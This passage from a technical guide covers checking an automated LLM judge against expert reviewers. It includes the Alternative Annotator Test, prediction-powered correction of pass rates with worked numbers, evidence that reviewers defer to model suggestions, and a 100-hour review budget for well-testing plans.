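The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is difficult when many experts each have time for only a few plans. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, from any mix of people. A program repeatedly draws a sample of items, replaces one human label on each with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than 10%.

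Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard set of instructions, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best instructions for each combination, 95 passed. About 100 items were often enough for the test. In one dataset with known answers, eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

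#### What neither test can show

Both tests use agreement among people as a substitute for the truth. If three experts all pass the wrong nitrate limit, a model that also passes it will match them perfectly, and a model that flags the error will appear to be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for this kind of label, the best possible judge always gives the majority's verdict, whether or not the majority is right.

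Weak reviewers can also make a model look good. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers could pass the test when people barely agreed with each other, so they recommend using it only if chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2. When a developer has only one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether they or the model come closer to the expert. The choice of recruits matters because almost any model could beat careless ones.

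### Correcting a judge's average with a few expert labels

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can help a developer estimate how many outputs are acceptable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted labels. For a pass rate, the formula is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

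Suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts review a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They pass 72% of the sample, and the judge passes 78% of it. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 80 + (72 − 78) = 74%.

#### How much more precise is the result?

The experts and the judge disagree on 28 of the 200 outputs. The judge passes 20 that the experts fail, and fails eight that they pass. The standard error of the corrected rate follows from these counts:

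1. Score each output −1 if only the judge passes it, +1 if only the experts do, and 0 if they agree. The average is (8 − 20)/200 = −0.06.
2. The variance of these scores is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000682.
3. The judge's rate on 10,000 outputs adds a little more uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.000016.
4. The square root of the total, 0.000698, is 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

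The expert labels alone would give an estimate of 72% with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/200), or 3.2 points. Without the judge, the experts would have to read about 290 outputs to reduce the standard error to 2.6 points, so the judge saves the developer about 90 expert reviews.

#### When the judge tracks the experts poorly

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but random disagreements add noise. With a poor judge, the corrected rate can be less precise than the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by adding a weight, *w*:

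corrected rate = experts' rate on the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the estimate. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best weight is roughly the experts' pass rate among outputs that the judge passes, minus their pass rate among outputs that it fails. In the example, these rates are 136/156 (87%) and 8/44 (18%), so *w* is about 0.69. The corrected rate becomes 73.4%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

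The pass rates are the same throughout the table, but the number of disagreements varies. The last two columns show how many expert labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Disagreements in 200 | Correlation between judge and experts | Equivalent labels, *w* = 1 | Equivalent labels, best *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 680 | 690 |
| 28 | 0.64 | 290 | 330 |
| 44 | 0.42 | 180 | 240 |
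| 60 | 0.21 | 130 | 210 |

The judge is 6 points too lenient in every row, yet it is worth anywhere from almost 500 extra labels to practically none. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. A correlation of 0.64 saves about 41% of the labels, while a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. To compare two models, the developer instead needs the correlation between the score differences that the judge and the experts give the two models on each task. When experts prefer one model's plan by a wide margin, the judge should too.

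A developer can use this to plan how many outputs experts need to read. To estimate a pass rate of around 72% to within 5 points, experts working alone would need to read about 310 outputs, compared with about 190 if they used the judge in the example with the best weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for more complicated cases, which reduce to the usual ones if the judge's verdicts are uninformative.

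#### Conditions and limits

The experts' sample has to be random. If it contained mostly doubtful plans, the correction would reflect the judge's mistakes on hard cases and be wrong for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also warns that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. A developer who adjusts the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 200 expert verdicts needs a new expert-reviewed sample to correct the judge's average.

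The 74% estimates the share of outputs that experts would pass, so it includes outputs with faults that experts consistently overlook. The correction also does not fix individual verdicts. The experts failed 20 of the 156 sampled outputs that the judge passed. At that rate, experts would reject about 1,000 of the 8,000 outputs that the judge passed overall, and the corrected average does not identify which ones.

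### Does a model's help make reviewers defer?

A model can also help experts with the plans they do read, for example by finding evidence or writing a critique. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

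The sources strongly influenced the physicians' decisions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The physicians marked whether each source supported the model's answer, and the table shows how these marks related to their decisions.

| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician corrected the answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
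| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so the percentages are uncertain. The sources were not assigned at random, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. They had all recorded their own answer first, so this precaution does not stop people from deferring, but it lets a developer count how often they do.

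Jain and colleagues varied what the model showed to raters of the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence were more accurate than unassisted raters when the model was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. When raters saw only search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Showing raters two opposing arguments kept them from deferring to the model but didn't improve their accuracy.

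Using these raters for the doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, when unassisted raters had become much more accurate, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Experts know more than these raters did, so such help may improve their accuracy less, and a confident wrong verdict may reduce it more.

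Assisted reviews also make poor test data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled texts after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, and the overlap between their labels and the model's rose by 40% or more. They also agreed with each other more often when the interface had already filled in the labels. The judge would look more accurate than it is if a developer tested it against such labels. Experts who read the random sample should therefore work without seeing the judge's verdict, even if they get help with other plans.

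### Spending 100 expert hours

Suppose a developer has 2,000 model-written plans for testing private wells and 100 hours of expert time. The developer wants to know how many plans would work and to stop the dangerous ones from reaching health officers. Reviewing every claim and step of a plan like the one in the nitrate example takes an expert about three hours, so 100 hours would cover only 33 plans. Instead, each expert spends 30 minutes on a plan, working through the steps and checking only the figures that could cause harm if wrong. An automatic fact-checker covers the other claims.

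| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric and try it on varied plans | 2 experts × 6 hours | 12 |
| Read a random sample | 100 plans × 30 minutes | 50 |
| Read part of the sample a second time | 20 plans × 30 minutes | 10 |
| Review hidden test plans | 16 plans × 30 minutes | 8 |
| Read plans that the judge is unsure about | 30 plans × 30 minutes | 15 |
| Settle disputes | 10 plans × 30 minutes | 5 |
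| Total | | 100 |

The random sample gets half the hours because it is the only part that can both correct the judge's average and reveal mistakes the judge makes with high confidence. If the judge does as well as in the earlier example, the developer will know the pass rate to within about 7 percentage points, compared with 9 from the expert labels alone. If the experts find no dangerous plans among the 100, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the plans are dangerous, which could still be as many as 59 plans.

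Experts should spend most of each half hour judging whether the plan would work. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. Real plans are probably harder to judge, since they don't come with a nearly identical version that shows where the flaw might be.

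If the judge is unsure about 300 plans, the experts can read only 30 of them, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. The developer should hold back the other 270, or have the model revise them and then judge them again. The developer also has to leave the 30 plans out of the corrected average, because they weren't chosen at random.

Half of the 16 hidden test plans could contain a planted fault, such as a storage time that is too long. The developer can add up the results over several rounds. The hours for disputes cover second readings that differ from the first and cases where an expert rejects a plan that the judge passed with high confidence.

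The Alternative Annotator Test would take more expert time than this budget allows. At 30 minutes a plan, three experts would need a total of 75 hours to label 50 plans. The developer could instead test the judge on a narrower question, such as whether a plan tells households what to do about a high result. If each verdict took two minutes, the experts would need a total of five hours, which the developer could take from the time set aside for doubtful plans.

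This allocation assumes that the judge is useful, which the developer can check after experts have reviewed the first 30 or 40 plans in the random sample. If the judge's verdicts barely correlate with the experts', the developer should stop using them to select plans and move the 15 hours set aside for doubtful cases to the random sample.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

An arrangement that works at first can stop working when the developer updates the judge or the model that writes the plans, or when users start asking for something new. The table lists some signs to look for.

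| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reject more of the plans that the judge passed with confidence | The judge or the plans have changed | Set the thresholds again with new expert labels |
| The gap between the judge's pass rate and the experts' grows | The judge has become more lenient | Stop using old corrections and draw a new sample |
| The judge sends fewer plans to experts, but the random sample contains as many faults as before | The judge is more confident but no more accurate | Lower the share of verdicts that it may give alone |
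| Experts almost never overrule the judge, and their reviews get shorter | The experts are deferring to it | Hide its verdicts and add hidden test plans where it is wrong |
| Experts' comments keep mentioning a fault that the rubric does not cover | The rubric is incomplete | Add a criterion and have the judge score the plans again |
| Officers report problems with plans that experts passed | The experts share a blind spot | Bring in a reviewer with a different background, or test a plan in the field |

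Small samples can produce false alarms. If the experts read 25 random plans a month, the gap between their pass rate and the judge's has a standard error of about 7 points. An increase in the gap from 6 points one month to 15 the next could easily be chance, so the developer should combine several months of data before changing the thresholds. But the developer should immediately investigate any dangerous plan that the judge passed with high confidence, because other plans may contain the same fault.
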